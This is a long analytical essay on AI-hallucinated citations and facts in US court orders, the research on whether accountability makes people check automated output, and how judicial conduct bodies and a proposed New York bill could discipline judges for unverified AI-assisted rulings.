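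Neither judge blamed the software. Wingate wrote of human oversight, which is much what the Quebec courts now demand of their judges, and Neals wrote of "human error". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) likewise notes that an intern and a clerk had used the AI and the judges had failed to catch the errors. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, says in ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame for 2 federal judges* that however talented the clerks are, "the judge is responsible for the final opinion."

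| Order | Where the AI text came from | Who issued it | Which check failed | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi restraining order, 20 July 2025 | A law clerk using Perplexity | Judge Wingate | The draft skipped chambers' usual review | The state, which had lost, after two days | A replacement order; removal of the original from the docket; a Senate inquiry; in October 2026, reassignment of the case, with no sanction |
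| Mississippi replacement order, 23 July 2025 | Probably left over from the clerk's draft | Judge Wingate | Nobody caught the nonexistent *Cousins* case | Two journalists, within a week | No correction reported; the Fifth Circuit criticised the citation in October 2026 |
| New Jersey CorMedix opinion, 30 June 2025 | An intern using ChatGPT against chambers policy | Judge Neals | The draft skipped chambers' usual review | Defence lawyers, after about three weeks | Withdrawal; a new opinion with a footnote; a Senate inquiry; no sanction reported |

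### The new procedures

Both judges changed how their chambers work. In Mississippi, Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it goes to him, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. In New Jersey, Neals has put his AI ban in writing and added to his existing review steps. The written ban covers all clerks and interns until the federal courts adopt permanent rules.

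The printouts are a good idea. Nobody can print *Cousins* from Westlaw, so a clerk preparing the bundle would have found the problem immediately. Printed opinions also make it easy to compare quotations, and the judge can quickly see whether the bundle is complete. This is more precise than anything in California's Standard 10.80 or the English guidance, and it requires little more than paper and an hour or two of a clerk's time.

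Most of the errors in Wingate's first order had nothing to do with case law. To catch them, the second clerk would have to check the wrong plaintiffs against the complaint, the four false phrases against House Bill 1193, and the invented declarations against the evidence. Wingate's letter commits the second clerk to an "independent review" but doesn't name any of these documents. A conscientious clerk would probably look at them anyway, but a tired one might check only the printed cases.

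Both judges said the drafts containing the errors never went through their existing review procedures. Adding another reviewer improves the review but does nothing for a draft that skips it. Chambers need some way to stop an unfinished draft from reaching the docket, such as a rule that court staff enter no order without a signed checklist. Wingate's printouts could help to some extent, since a draft without them is visibly unfinished, but only if the person who uploads the order checks for them.

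Neals's written ban should at least prevent arguments about what the rule was, but it might not have stopped this intern, who also ignored the law school's policy. Neals distinguishes generative AI used to draft content from ordinary research tools with AI built in, which he considers unavoidable. As legal databases add features that write whole answers, clerks may find it hard to tell the two apart. Wingate's letter doesn't ban AI or require clerks to tell him when they have used it.

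That last omission seems to be a mistake. Neals did not know that his intern had used ChatGPT, so he had no reason to be more suspicious of the draft. A judge who knows that paragraphs 10 to 20 came from a chatbot can read them more sceptically or ask the clerk to show the sources. Wingate could have required disclosure more easily than Neals, because he had no ban that would discourage staff from admitting they had used AI.

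### Errors that nobody reports

Opposing lawyers found the errors in both original orders. They wanted to overturn or weaken the rulings, and they had the skill and money to check them. Mississippi's attorney general has a staff of lawyers, and companies fighting securities claims almost always have lawyers too. A tenant in Ms Reyes's position who lost her home because of an invented case might not know how to search for it.

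Even the state's well-resourced lawyers missed the problem with *Cousins*. They complained about the parties, the declarations and the wording of the Act, but the problem became public through two reporters who searched for the citation. Most orders never attract a reporter, but this one blocked a controversial law and had already been in the news for its mistakes.

For these reasons, the two cases can't show how often judges issue orders with AI errors. Suppose they were the only two federal cases to come to light in a year. There would have been about four faulty orders if opponents catch half of all such errors, or about a hundred if they catch one in fifty, and the public record is consistent with either figure.

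The two known cases involved the most blatant kind of error, in which a reader could look up a party, quotation or case and fail to find it. Neither involved an AI summary that left out the losing side's best argument, or a real precedent described slightly too broadly. Orders with those errors may be more common, but they look normal, and a losing lawyer who spots the problem will argue on appeal that the judge got the law wrong, so people may never find out that AI was involved.

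Successful checks are just as hard to see. If a clerk deletes a false citation before an order is issued, the order is clean and nobody reports the error to a senator. The Mississippi and New Jersey cases therefore don't show that review by chambers doesn't work. If the judges' accounts are right, neither draft went through the usual review. The one check that did take place, on the Mississippi replacement, missed *Cousins*, but it was part of a hurried correction and is little evidence of how well review works under normal conditions.

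Researchers could better estimate how often AI errors reach court orders by checking every citation in a random sample of published orders from before and after 2022. The older orders would show how often judges and clerks made such mistakes without chatbots, which the Wingate and Neals cases don't show. A rise in citations to nonexistent cases would be fairly strong evidence that AI errors are getting through, since people working by hand often get page numbers wrong but very rarely invent a decision. The sample would have to include orders that judges later withdrew, so courts would need to keep the originals where people can find them.

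## Whether being answerable makes people check

A responsibility clause might keep AI errors out of orders even if it specifies no checks, provided that people look at a result more carefully when they expect to answer for it. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1990s, mostly on students and pilots using automated aids. Nobody seems to have tested it on judges by telling half of them that they will have to explain their AI-assisted orders to a reviewer, then counting the errors each half misses.

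### Students and pilots

In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft by watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when something needed attention. Half of them had a computer aid that prompted them to act. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid failed to prompt them for six events, and they missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted them.

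The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who had it also did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Similarly, an AI tool in chambers might improve the average draft but make a clerk less likely to notice the errors it introduces.

Nobody in that experiment had to justify their performance. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance (*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, 1996). In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins lists a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick among those in which accountability improved performance.

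*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable. The result offers some support for responsibility clauses, since accountability seems to have protected people from a bad tool. But the sample was small, and the students had no prior professional duty to be careful.

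Professional pilots do have such a duty, and the results for them were different. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays, through simulated flights in which they could miss a problem or follow a wrong instruction. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who reported that they *felt* accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

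Perhaps the pilots were so used to answering for their flights that a reminder added nothing. Careful people may also tend both to feel accountable and to double-check, in which case the feeling didn't cause the checking. The researchers couldn't rule that out because they made this comparison after the experiment.

Judges are more like the pilots than the students. They have taken an oath and have signed their decisions for years, and most of them hardly need guidance to know that they are responsible. If the pilot results carry over, a responsibility clause will change little for judges who already feel accountable, and a firmer clause may not make the others feel accountable.

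### Who is asking, and when

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock told *Government Executive* (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. But people think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will answer to an audience they respect, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

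Someone who knows what the audience wants to hear can supply it, but someone who doesn't has to anticipate a range of objections. After committing to a position in public, a person may find it easier to look for better arguments for it than to reconsider it. In one of Tetlock's early experiments, on a legal decision, people who were held accountable remembered the evidence better and did not give extra weight to what they read first.

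Judges meet some of the conditions. They know in advance that an order will carry their name, and they may not know which appeal judges would review it. But they are usually questioned after the order is public, when it is tempting to defend it. Wingate's refusal to explain his errors fits that pattern.

A clerk usually knows whose approval the draft needs. In *Do the Right Thing*, accountability sometimes led advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Likewise, a clerk who expects the judge to side with Ms Reyes may feel fully accountable and still check the wrong things, because the clerk has little reason to look for the 2022 decision against her.

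According to a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts, accountability may change what people say they think without changing how they think. A judge might therefore word an order more cautiously even though nobody in chambers has looked up the sources it cites.

### Answering for the result or for the work

What a person has to answer for also matters. A clerk has outcome accountability if the judge asks only whether the order in Reyes's case was right, and process accountability if the judge asks how the clerk reached it, including which cases the clerk read and what the bank statements showed. Quebec's rule that no error can be attributed to the tool is about outcomes, while Wingate's new requirement to print every cited case is closer to process accountability.

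Outcome accountability leaves people free to choose their methods, but it rewards luck. A judge who checks nothing and happens to sign an order without errors has nothing to explain. Process accountability can catch that judge, and it tends to make people consider more of the available information. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) point out that people may also consider more irrelevant information. A clerk who has to show thorough work might add ten unnecessary citations that somebody would then have to check.

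### False AI output

In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz tested accountability with generative AI. Across six experiments, 1,370 people played employees who had to review AI-generated material before using it. In one experiment, about 200 participants reviewed four social media posts for a clothes shop. Two posts contained errors that anyone could catch by comparing them with the client's instructions, such as a claim that the shop was open 24 hours a day. The researchers told some participants to verify the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others had to do only basic verification, and no manager would review their work.

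People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, which Le and Kunz define as deliberately neglecting to check AI output. Complacent people were more likely to accept the false posts. In another experiment, 160 retail workers reviewed an AI report on customer feedback. The report included a false statement, and each extra point on the complacency scale raised the odds of accepting the report by about 70%. Their years of retail experience made no significant difference to their complacency.

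The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but their main analysis used how accountable each person felt rather than which group they were in, so it has the same problem as the pilot study. Feeling accountable was also linked to accepting false posts only through self-reported complacency, and had no significant effect of its own once the analysis controlled for complacency. The accountable group was also told to verify thoroughly, so some of the benefit may have come from that instruction.

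The experiment on workload is the most relevant to courts. In it, 279 people handled a refund request for which the AI had left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. When the task was complicated and the workload heavy, each one-point drop in felt accountability was associated with a 0.37-point rise in complacency. In the other conditions, the rise was at most 0.14 points and not statistically significant. Accountability therefore seems to matter most for busy people, which supporters of responsibility clauses could cite in their favor. But the participants had only read that they were busy, while a judge with a real queue of cases may feel fully accountable and still not have ten hours to check an order.

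Le and Kunz found that among people who believed they were working as part of a team, the complacent ones were less willing to oversee the AI's output. They found no such link among people working alone. Judges' chambers are small teams, and a clerk might assume that the judge will read the cases while the judge assumes that the clerk already has.

The last experiment compared outcome accountability with process accountability in a warranty claim. More complacent people were more likely to accept the AI's faulty letter if the company judged them on following its procedures, but not if it judged them on the result. This seems to favour the general responsibility clause over a list of checks. However, for people of average complacency, the kind of accountability made no significant difference. The process group also only had to show that they had followed the company's procedures. The experiment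 did not test a much more demanding check, such as a judge asking what *Marsh* decided.

### Judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges varied their training, not their accountability. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. Another received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. A control group took the general course without receiving JudgeGPT.

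Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who had the tool and the general course. They also made more requests to improve or summarise text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify. Both groups were equally answerable for their rulings, so the training must have caused the difference. A court that wants judges to avoid the riskiest uses may therefore achieve more by teaching them to recognise those uses than by reminding them that they are responsible.

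The experiment offers less evidence about errors. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts with a median share of these trained judges resolved 6.3% more cases a year and had slightly fewer appeals. They also measured readability, length and overall writing quality. A well-written judgment can still cite a nonexistent case, and if neither party notices, the error will not show up in the appeal rate.

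### Lawyers and the threat of fines

Like judges, lawyers sign work that AI may have helped write, and courts can fine them or refer them to a regulator if the citations are false. If accountability makes people check, lawyers ought to be checking their citations.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material that a party relied on. It had about 712 entries at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had roughly tripled to 2,184 entries, of which 1,492 were from the United States (Vaquill, 2026). *Commit or Abstain?* probably takes its slightly higher figure from the same database.

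A rising count of briefs with false citations does not show that sanctions fail, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 2% contain a false citation, for a total of 200. Fines then lead lawyers to check more, and the rate falls to 1%, but they now file 60,000 AI-assisted briefs, of which 600 contain a false citation. The count has tripled even though the rate has halved. The count would also have tripled if lawyers had ignored the fines and filed 30,000 AI-assisted briefs at the old rate.

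Opponents and judges have also become more suspicious, so they probably catch a larger share of false citations than before. In a passage quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin warns that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. The database also includes people who represent themselves and so don't risk losing a licence.

Charlotin's individual entries are more informative than the total because they record who used the AI, the kind of error and any penalty. His entry for *Munir*, a UK immigration case from November 2025, lists one invented case, four misrepresented ones and a referral of the lawyer to a professional regulator. With similar records and a random sample of filings, researchers could compare courts before and after they introduced heavier fines.

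An analysis of 114 cases involving lawyers, published by Stanford CIS, found that the lawyers came overwhelmingly from solo practices or small firms. If accountability were enough, one might expect these lawyers to be the most careful, because they have few colleagues to blame. But they are also less likely to have a colleague to read the brief or money for a good legal database. Like the earlier comparison, this one lacks a count of all AI-assisted cases, and small firms may simply file a large share of them.

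*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of Indian law students, suggests that knowing about a penalty may do less to make people check than having come across fabricated citations. Most of the students, 81.6%, knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Experience may have taught them to check, but students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show which came first.

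People may be more likely to check their work when they expect a specific challenge than when they face a general threat. Workers in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses, interviewed for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), said they checked AI output when they expected to have to defend it to outsiders. One sales and marketing lead looked for supporting references even when the output seemed correct. Lawyers on a contested motion are in a similar position, since the other side will probably read their brief closely. But a judge writing an order against a tenant who has no lawyer may not expect anyone to look up the cases it cites.

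### What federal judges report

Jaitley and colleagues surveyed US federal judges in December 2025, about six weeks after Wingate and Neals explained their errors. Of the 112 who replied, 22% used AI in their work at least weekly and 38% never used it. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Only two judges reported using AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two reported using it to make decisions.

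Almost half of the judges said their court administration had not provided AI training, and another 16% weren't sure. About three-quarters of those who could attend training did. The differences between types of judge are large, though each figure below is based on only 30 to 43 replies. The table leaves out the appeals courts, from which only six judges replied.

| | Bankruptcy judges | Magistrate judges | District judges |
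|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work daily or weekly | 32% | 22% | 14% |
| Never use AI at work | 36% | 38% | 47% |
| Attended AI training from the court | 37% | 40% | 17% |
| Permit or encourage AI in chambers | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| Formally prohibit it in chambers | 7% | 27% | 26% |
| Have no official policy | 33% | 23% | 14% |

The survey had no questions about verification, so it doesn't show how often judges or clerks check AI output, how long they spend on it, how many errors they find, or whether judges who feel more accountable check more. The answers about use are also slightly unreliable, because 15 judges named tools they use, then said in reply to a later question that they don't use AI in their work.

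Some judges nevertheless wrote about checking in their comments. One judge's only rule for chambers was that someone must independently verify everything AI produces. Another, in a clear case of outcome accountability, had no official policy and told staff and lawyers that they could use any source they liked, adding, "I care about the result being correct." A third described citing invented cases as a "terminable offense", so clerks in that chambers have a much stronger personal reason to check than the judge does.

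The threat of dismissal, like a ban, might also make clerks hide their use of AI. Several judges did not know whether or how people in their chambers used it. Dismissing clerks for failing to check, but never for admitting they used AI, would reduce this problem.

Some judges avoid AI because they fear an error. One refused to use it for deciding cases and would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. Another had stopped exploring AI because of the recent judicial errors. Accountability may therefore prevent some AI errors without making anyone check more. The judges who still use AI would then be those who worry least about being caught, or those who trust their own checks.

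### Busy judges who rarely face sanctions

One judge in the survey had carried between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time and doubted that chambers would find hallucinated cases in lawyers' briefs unless opposing counsel pointed them out. The judge worried about hallucinations and favoured stiff sanctions for careless lawyers, so a lack of concern was hardly the problem. More accountability might persuade such a judge to spend more time on one case, but that time would have to come from other cases.

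The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* notes that lawyers face sanctions for AI errors while judges face few formal consequences. Judges may also rarely learn of their errors. Suppose a judge issues 200 AI-assisted orders a year and 5% contain an AI error. If the parties notice one error in fifty, the judge will hear about one every five years. The judge could reasonably conclude that the existing checks work, despite issuing ten faulty orders a year.

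The lack of fines may matter less than this suggests, because judges care about their reputations. Wingate and Neals had to explain themselves to a senator in letters that became public, and the judge who would consider resigning doesn't need a fine as an incentive. But damage to a judge's reputation, like a fine, depends on someone discovering the error. The experiments give some reason to think a responsibility clause helps people who would not otherwise feel accountable, such as a new intern, but there is much less evidence that it makes an experienced judge check more.

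A court could come closer to Tetlock's conditions by telling chambers in advance that a judge from another district will pick a few unsigned draft orders at random each month. The reviewer would ask how chambers had checked each citation and fact, but would not question the decision. Clerks would not know the reviewer's views or which orders the reviewer would pick, and they would have no published mistake to defend. If the court started with a randomly chosen half of its chambers and later rechecked a sample of orders from both halves, it would also have run the missing experiment.

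## Whether judicial conduct bodies can enforce the duty

Courts can fine lawyers who file false citations, but no similar rule applies to judges. In Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, Frohock contrasts judges with lawyers, who certify under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules that whatever they sign has a basis in fact and law. In October 2025, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts told Senator Grassley how judges can punish lawyers over AI errors, but did not mention discipline for judges.

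Any penalty for a judge would normally come from a conduct body, a commission, council or office that investigates complaints about judges and can discipline them or recommend discipline. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of an American conduct body disciplining a judge over an AI error. However, Reuters identified at least three US cases in which judges acknowledged AI fabrications in their rulings, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026). Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) mentions an Oklahoma judge alongside Wingate and Neals.

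Complaints may have been made without becoming public, because conduct bodies do much of their work in confidence, partly to protect witnesses from retaliation and judges from baseless allegations. The Judicial Conduct Reporter (2019) adds that confidentiality lets a commission caution a judge about minor misconduct without publicity. A judge may already have received a private caution over an AI hallucination.

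Someone who loses a case because of an invented precedent can't sue the judge for damages. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that an Indiana judge was immune even though he had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, with no hearing and no lawyer for the girl. American judges lose this protection only if the act was not judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Issuing an order is a judicial act however carelessly chambers drafted it, and federal courts have generally extended the immunity to law clerks who help with decisions. The usual justification is that judges who feared lawsuits from losing parties might favour whichever side was more likely to sue.

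### A federal complaint, step by step

Congress can impeach federal judges, but impeachment is too drastic for most misconduct. The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980 covers the rest. *An Unfinished Dialogue* (Hellman, 2019) recounts that senators at first strongly supported a central tribunal that could remove judges without impeachment. Congress instead passed an Act that leaves discipline mostly to other judges in the same circuit, the regional group of federal courts under one appeals court.

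Under the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Rules for Judicial-Conduct and Judicial-Disability Proceedings* (2019), anyone may complain about a judge, whether or not the judge's conduct harmed them. For example, a librarian in Jackson with no part in the case might read that Wingate's restraining order wrongly named the Mississippi Library Association as a plaintiff and relied on declarations from people who are not in the record. She could complain by sending a short written statement of the facts to the clerk of the Fifth Circuit.

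The circuit's chief judge could also have started the process without her, using information from any source, including a newspaper. Other judges have a duty to pass on reliable information about conduct that is reasonably likely to amount to misconduct. Enforcement therefore requires someone to notice the error, but that person doesn't have to be a litigant.

The librarian must allege "conduct prejudicial to the effective and expeditious administration of the business of the courts". The Judicial Conference's examples include bribery, harassment and retaliation. The list doesn't mention careless drafting, but it isn't exhaustive. The federal judges' code of conduct requires competent and diligent work, though a breach of the code is not automatically misconduct under the Act. The Judicial Conference's commentary gives the example of rules on gifts and outside income, where an inadvertent,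 minor breach that the judge promptly remedies might not be misconduct, but a pattern of breaches might well be.

The chief judge then reviews the complaint under the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* and may conduct a limited inquiry, which can include asking Wingate for a written response, speaking to the law clerk who used Perplexity and reading the drafts. The librarian would not see Wingate's response unless Wingate agreed. The chief judge may not decide any fact that is reasonably in dispute, so if Wingate and the clerk disagreed about whether Wingate had read the draft, the chief judge couldn't settle it at this stage.

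Most of the grounds for ending a complaint without discipline apply at this stage. The chief judge can dismiss a complaint that is frivolous, lacks evidence, or is "directly related to the merits of a decision or procedural ruling". The chief judge can also end the matter because the accused judge has taken appropriate corrective action or because later events have made discipline unnecessary. The librarian can ask the circuit's judicial council, a governing body of judges, to review the outcome. If the council refuses, she has no further appeal.

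After the merits exclusion, Wingate's best argument would be that he took corrective action. He replaced the order within three days and later changed how his chambers check drafts. But under Rule 11 of the conduct rules (unrelated to the Rule 11 for lawyers), a voluntary correction should acknowledge the problem as well as remedy it. Wingate would have had trouble meeting that test in August 2025, when he was calling the errors clerical and refusing to explain them. His October letter improved his position, although the corrected order still cited *Cousins*. A chief judge might also decide that the Fifth Circuit's later reassignment of the case made discipline unnecessary. That would be generous, because reassigning one case does nothing for the parties in Wingate's other cases.

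If the complaint goes forward, the chief judge appoints a special committee of circuit and district judges. The committee can issue subpoenas, and it reports to the judicial council. The council can reprimand the judge privately or publicly, stop assigning the judge new cases for a set period, or ask the judge to retire. It cannot remove a district judge or cut the judge's pay. In the worst cases, it can refer the matter to the Judicial Conference, which can tell the House of Representatives that impeachment may be justified.

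Bankruptcy and magistrate judges have less protection than district judges because they serve fixed terms and other judges can remove them for misconduct. In Jaitley and colleagues' survey, they were also more likely than district judges to use AI every week. The threat of discipline is therefore strongest for the federal judges who use AI most.

Suspension from new cases can be a severe sanction. The Federal Circuit, a specialist appeals court, has kept Judge Pauline Newman off cases since 2023 because she would not cooperate with an inquiry into her fitness. Law360's *Newman's Roadblocks Guide Judicial Conduct Reform Bill* reports that her suspension has exposed gaps in the Act that a newly introduced bill could address.

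Courts can also act less formally. Wingate's district stopped assigning him new civil cases in 2017 because of his backlog, according to Law360. The Judicial Conference encourages chief judges to try informal correction first when it seems likely to work. For a first AI error, that might mean a conversation, a new checking procedure and a review of a few recent orders. This is probably the most useful response, but the public would not hear about it.

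### Legal error or neglect of duty?

The librarian would probably lose because of the merits exclusion, the rule that conduct bodies do not review whether a judicial decision was legally right. The exclusion spares judges from defending every ruling twice, first on appeal and then before a disciplinary panel.

Chief judges have applied it even when a complaint alleged neglect. In OpenJurist's *In Re Charge of Judicial Misconduct*, the complaints accused judges of making rulings that helped a fraudulent scheme in a bankruptcy and of neglecting to protect the victims. The chief judge dismissed them because the victims could have appealed against each ruling or failure to rule, and the reviewing judges agreed. The Seventh Circuit dismissed another complaint about a bankruptcy ruling even though the time for an appeal had long passed. It explained that the Act "is not a substitute form of appellate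 review".

On this approach, a nonexistent case in an order is an error of law, like relying on a case that a higher court has overruled. Both leave the decision without proper support, and the remedy for both is an appeal. An expert who spoke to The Washington Times (2025) about the Wingate and Neals orders disagreed, calling AI errors "a serious failure of basic judicial duties" that an appeal doesn't simply fix. Bruce Green, who directs a legal ethics centre at Fordham Law School, told Law360 that issuing an opinion with nonexistent decisions or untrue facts "is not competent and diligent", whether or not AI was the cause. But he thought it "highly unlikely" that either federal judge would face a sanction for one such instance.

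The two sides are partly talking about different allegations. To decide whether a judge misunderstood *Marsh*, a conduct body would have to interpret a precedent, which is an appeal court's job. Whether the judge signed the order without reading it doesn't depend on which party deserved to win. A complaint that *Cousins* does not exist falls between the two. Anyone can confirm it without having a view on Mississippi's diversity law, but a false citation doesn't show how the judge worked, since chambers might have checked 30 citations and missed one. A complainant who wants to get past the merits exclusion should therefore concentrate on the missing check and say as little as possible about the result.

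Even that may not work, because the exclusion covers any allegation that "calls into question the correctness of a judge's ruling". A chief judge could read those words broadly enough to cover every complaint about a false citation.

The Judicial Conference has a more helpful approach to delay. Taking too long over one case is not normally treated as misconduct, but habitual delay in a significant number of unrelated cases can be. Failure to verify is similar to delay because both mostly concern how a judge works. If chief judges treated them alike, a single unchecked order would be left to appeal, but a judge who habitually issued unchecked orders would be subject to the disciplinary process.

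Habit is hard to establish, though. In 2008 the Judicial Conference's conduct committee considered Manuel Real, a Los Angeles federal judge who had repeatedly failed to give reasons for rulings when the law required them. The committee said this would be misconduct only if the practice was virtually habitual and clear and convincing evidence showed that the judge was deliberately departing from the law or wilfully indifferent to it. A judge who keeps signing unread AI drafts after a warning might meet that test. Neals, who banned AI and withdrew one faulty opinion, clearly would not.

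State courts differ slightly on when legal error becomes misconduct. In *Oberholzer v. Commission on Judicial Performance* (1999), California's Supreme Court reviewed an advisory letter, a mild sanction, that the state's commission had sent to a judge over a ruling. The court held that legal error is not misconduct by itself. There must also be clear and convincing evidence of bad faith, bias, abuse of authority, intentional disregard of the law, disregard for fundamental rights, or any purpose other than the faithful discharge of judicial duty.

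Ordinary carelessness doesn't fit easily into that list. A commission could argue that a judge who doesn't read an order isn't faithfully discharging the duty to decide, but the *Oberholzer* test concerns the judge's purpose, and clearing a backlog is a proper purpose. This weakens the case for California's decision to rely on its ethical code instead of making Standard 10.80 binding. If an unchecked citation is mere legal error under *Oberholzer*, the binding rules behind the standard may be hard to enforce until the judge has done something much worse.

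Louisiana's test gives a commission more grounds for discipline. In *In re Quirk* (1997), the state's Supreme Court did not discipline Thomas Quirk, a Lake Charles city judge who had ordered people to attend church as a condition of probation. But it held that a legal error can be misconduct if the judge acted against clear and settled law and the error was also egregious, part of a pattern or made in bad faith.

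The law is clear that a judge may not rely on a case that doesn't exist, so relying on a hallucinated case easily meets the first half of the *Quirk* test. It is harder to show that the error was egregious. One invented case in a list of six supporting authorities probably isn't egregious, but an invented case given as the only reason for evicting Ms Reyes might be. A commission applying *Quirk* could reach that conclusion without evidence of bad intentions, which would be difficult under *Oberholzer*.

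### State commissions

An eviction case like Reyes's would normally be in a state court, so a complaint about the judge would go to a state commission. State commissions have a better chance of enforcing a duty to verify than the federal circuits do, as Bruce Green also predicted to Law360. Many commissions can seek sanctions that the Constitution rules out for federal judges with life tenure.

Judicial conduct bodies still discipline few judges in public. The Judicial Conduct Reporter's *State judicial discipline in 2023* (2024) counts about 121 public outcomes across the United States that year. Seven judges lost their jobs, and commissions ended proceedings against another 15 who agreed to resign or retire and never return to judicial office.

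Private discipline fills some of the gap. USA TODAY Network's *Michigan judicial misconduct report details private discipline in 2025* (2026) describes a caution for improper contempt sentencing and serious admonishments of two judges for procedural failures. It also mentions a judge whose negligence could have led to a wrongful arrest. Michigan's commission, which resolved 556 grievances that year, is evidently concerned with negligence and procedure as well as corruption. A judge who issued an AI-assisted order without checking it could plausibly face similar discipline.

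Judicial conduct commissions can apply duties already in the codes without a new rule on AI. The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, requires judges to work competently and diligently, to decide the cases assigned to them, and to make staff under their control act consistently with the judge's own obligations. None of these duties mentions AI, but when a judge uses it, they roughly mean checking the draft, not letting the chatbot choose the outcome, and knowing what the clerk did.

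Michigan comes closest to attaching a penalty to a responsibility clause. Under its *Standards of Judicial Conduct* (2026), a judge is "personally responsible" for the judge's own behaviour and for the proper conduct and administration of the court. The same rule lists misconduct in office and persistent failure to perform judicial duties among the grounds for discipline. Michigan's court rules also protect a judge who makes a wrong decision in good faith and with due diligence, but a judge who checked nothing would have trouble showing due diligence. The conduct body could then ask what checking the judge had done without deciding whether the decision was legally right.

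Judges can also be disciplined for failing to supervise staff. In 2009, Indiana's Supreme Court suspended Judge Grant Hawkins for 60 days without pay. Delays in his court had kept a man in prison for nearly two years after DNA evidence cleared him of rape, and part of Hawkins's misconduct was failing to supervise the commissioner and staff who handled the case. The precedent is useful for AI because Hawkins had not personally lost the paperwork. But the harm was extraordinary, and a commission would be unlikely to suspend a judge over a clerk's invented citation that the judge corrected within a week.

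It is less clear who should be disciplined when the false material comes from a party. A Georgia prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft briefs in Hannah Payne's murder case and an order that the trial court issued denying Payne a new trial. The state's Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. A judge has no duty to supervise a prosecutor like a clerk. But the judge's duty to work competently and diligently still applies to a proposed order, and the false citations were just as dangerous to Payne coming from a lawyer.

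### New York's proposed offence

Michelle Hinchey, a New York state senator, introduced a bill on 16 November 2026 that would settle part of this dispute by statute. Judges would commit misconduct if they knowingly or recklessly included, relied on or adopted fabricated legal authority in their judicial writing. Using AI would not be misconduct in itself, so the Post-Journal's headline, *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026), is misleading. Hinchey told the Queens Daily Eagle that the law would be the first of its kind in the country and that she would push for it in the 2027 session. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which would enforce the law, was still reviewing the bill.

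The commission would have to consider the number of false authorities, how material they were and whether they affected the outcome. It would also look at the verification procedures that applied, the judge's training, and whether the judge repeated the error or corrected it promptly. Good-faith interpretation and immaterial clerical errors would not be misconduct. Bot Mutiny reports that "fabricated" would cover both invented sources and seriously false descriptions of real ones, so the draft order's account of *Marsh* might qualify. The commission could also refer a finding to the state Assembly for possible impeachment. Neither a misconduct finding nor impeachment would reverse the eviction, so Reyes would still have to appeal.

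The bill covers only legal authority. If Wingate had been a New York judge, it would have covered *Cousins* and the false quotations from the Mississippi Act, but apparently not the invented declarations or the wrong plaintiffs. It apparently wouldn't have covered overlooking the payment returned to Reyes on 5 May either, although that mistake could make someone lose a case more easily than a bad citation would. The drafters may have chosen legal authority because it is the easiest thing to check from outside. They could also have covered references to evidence that doesn't exist in the record, which are almost as easy to check.

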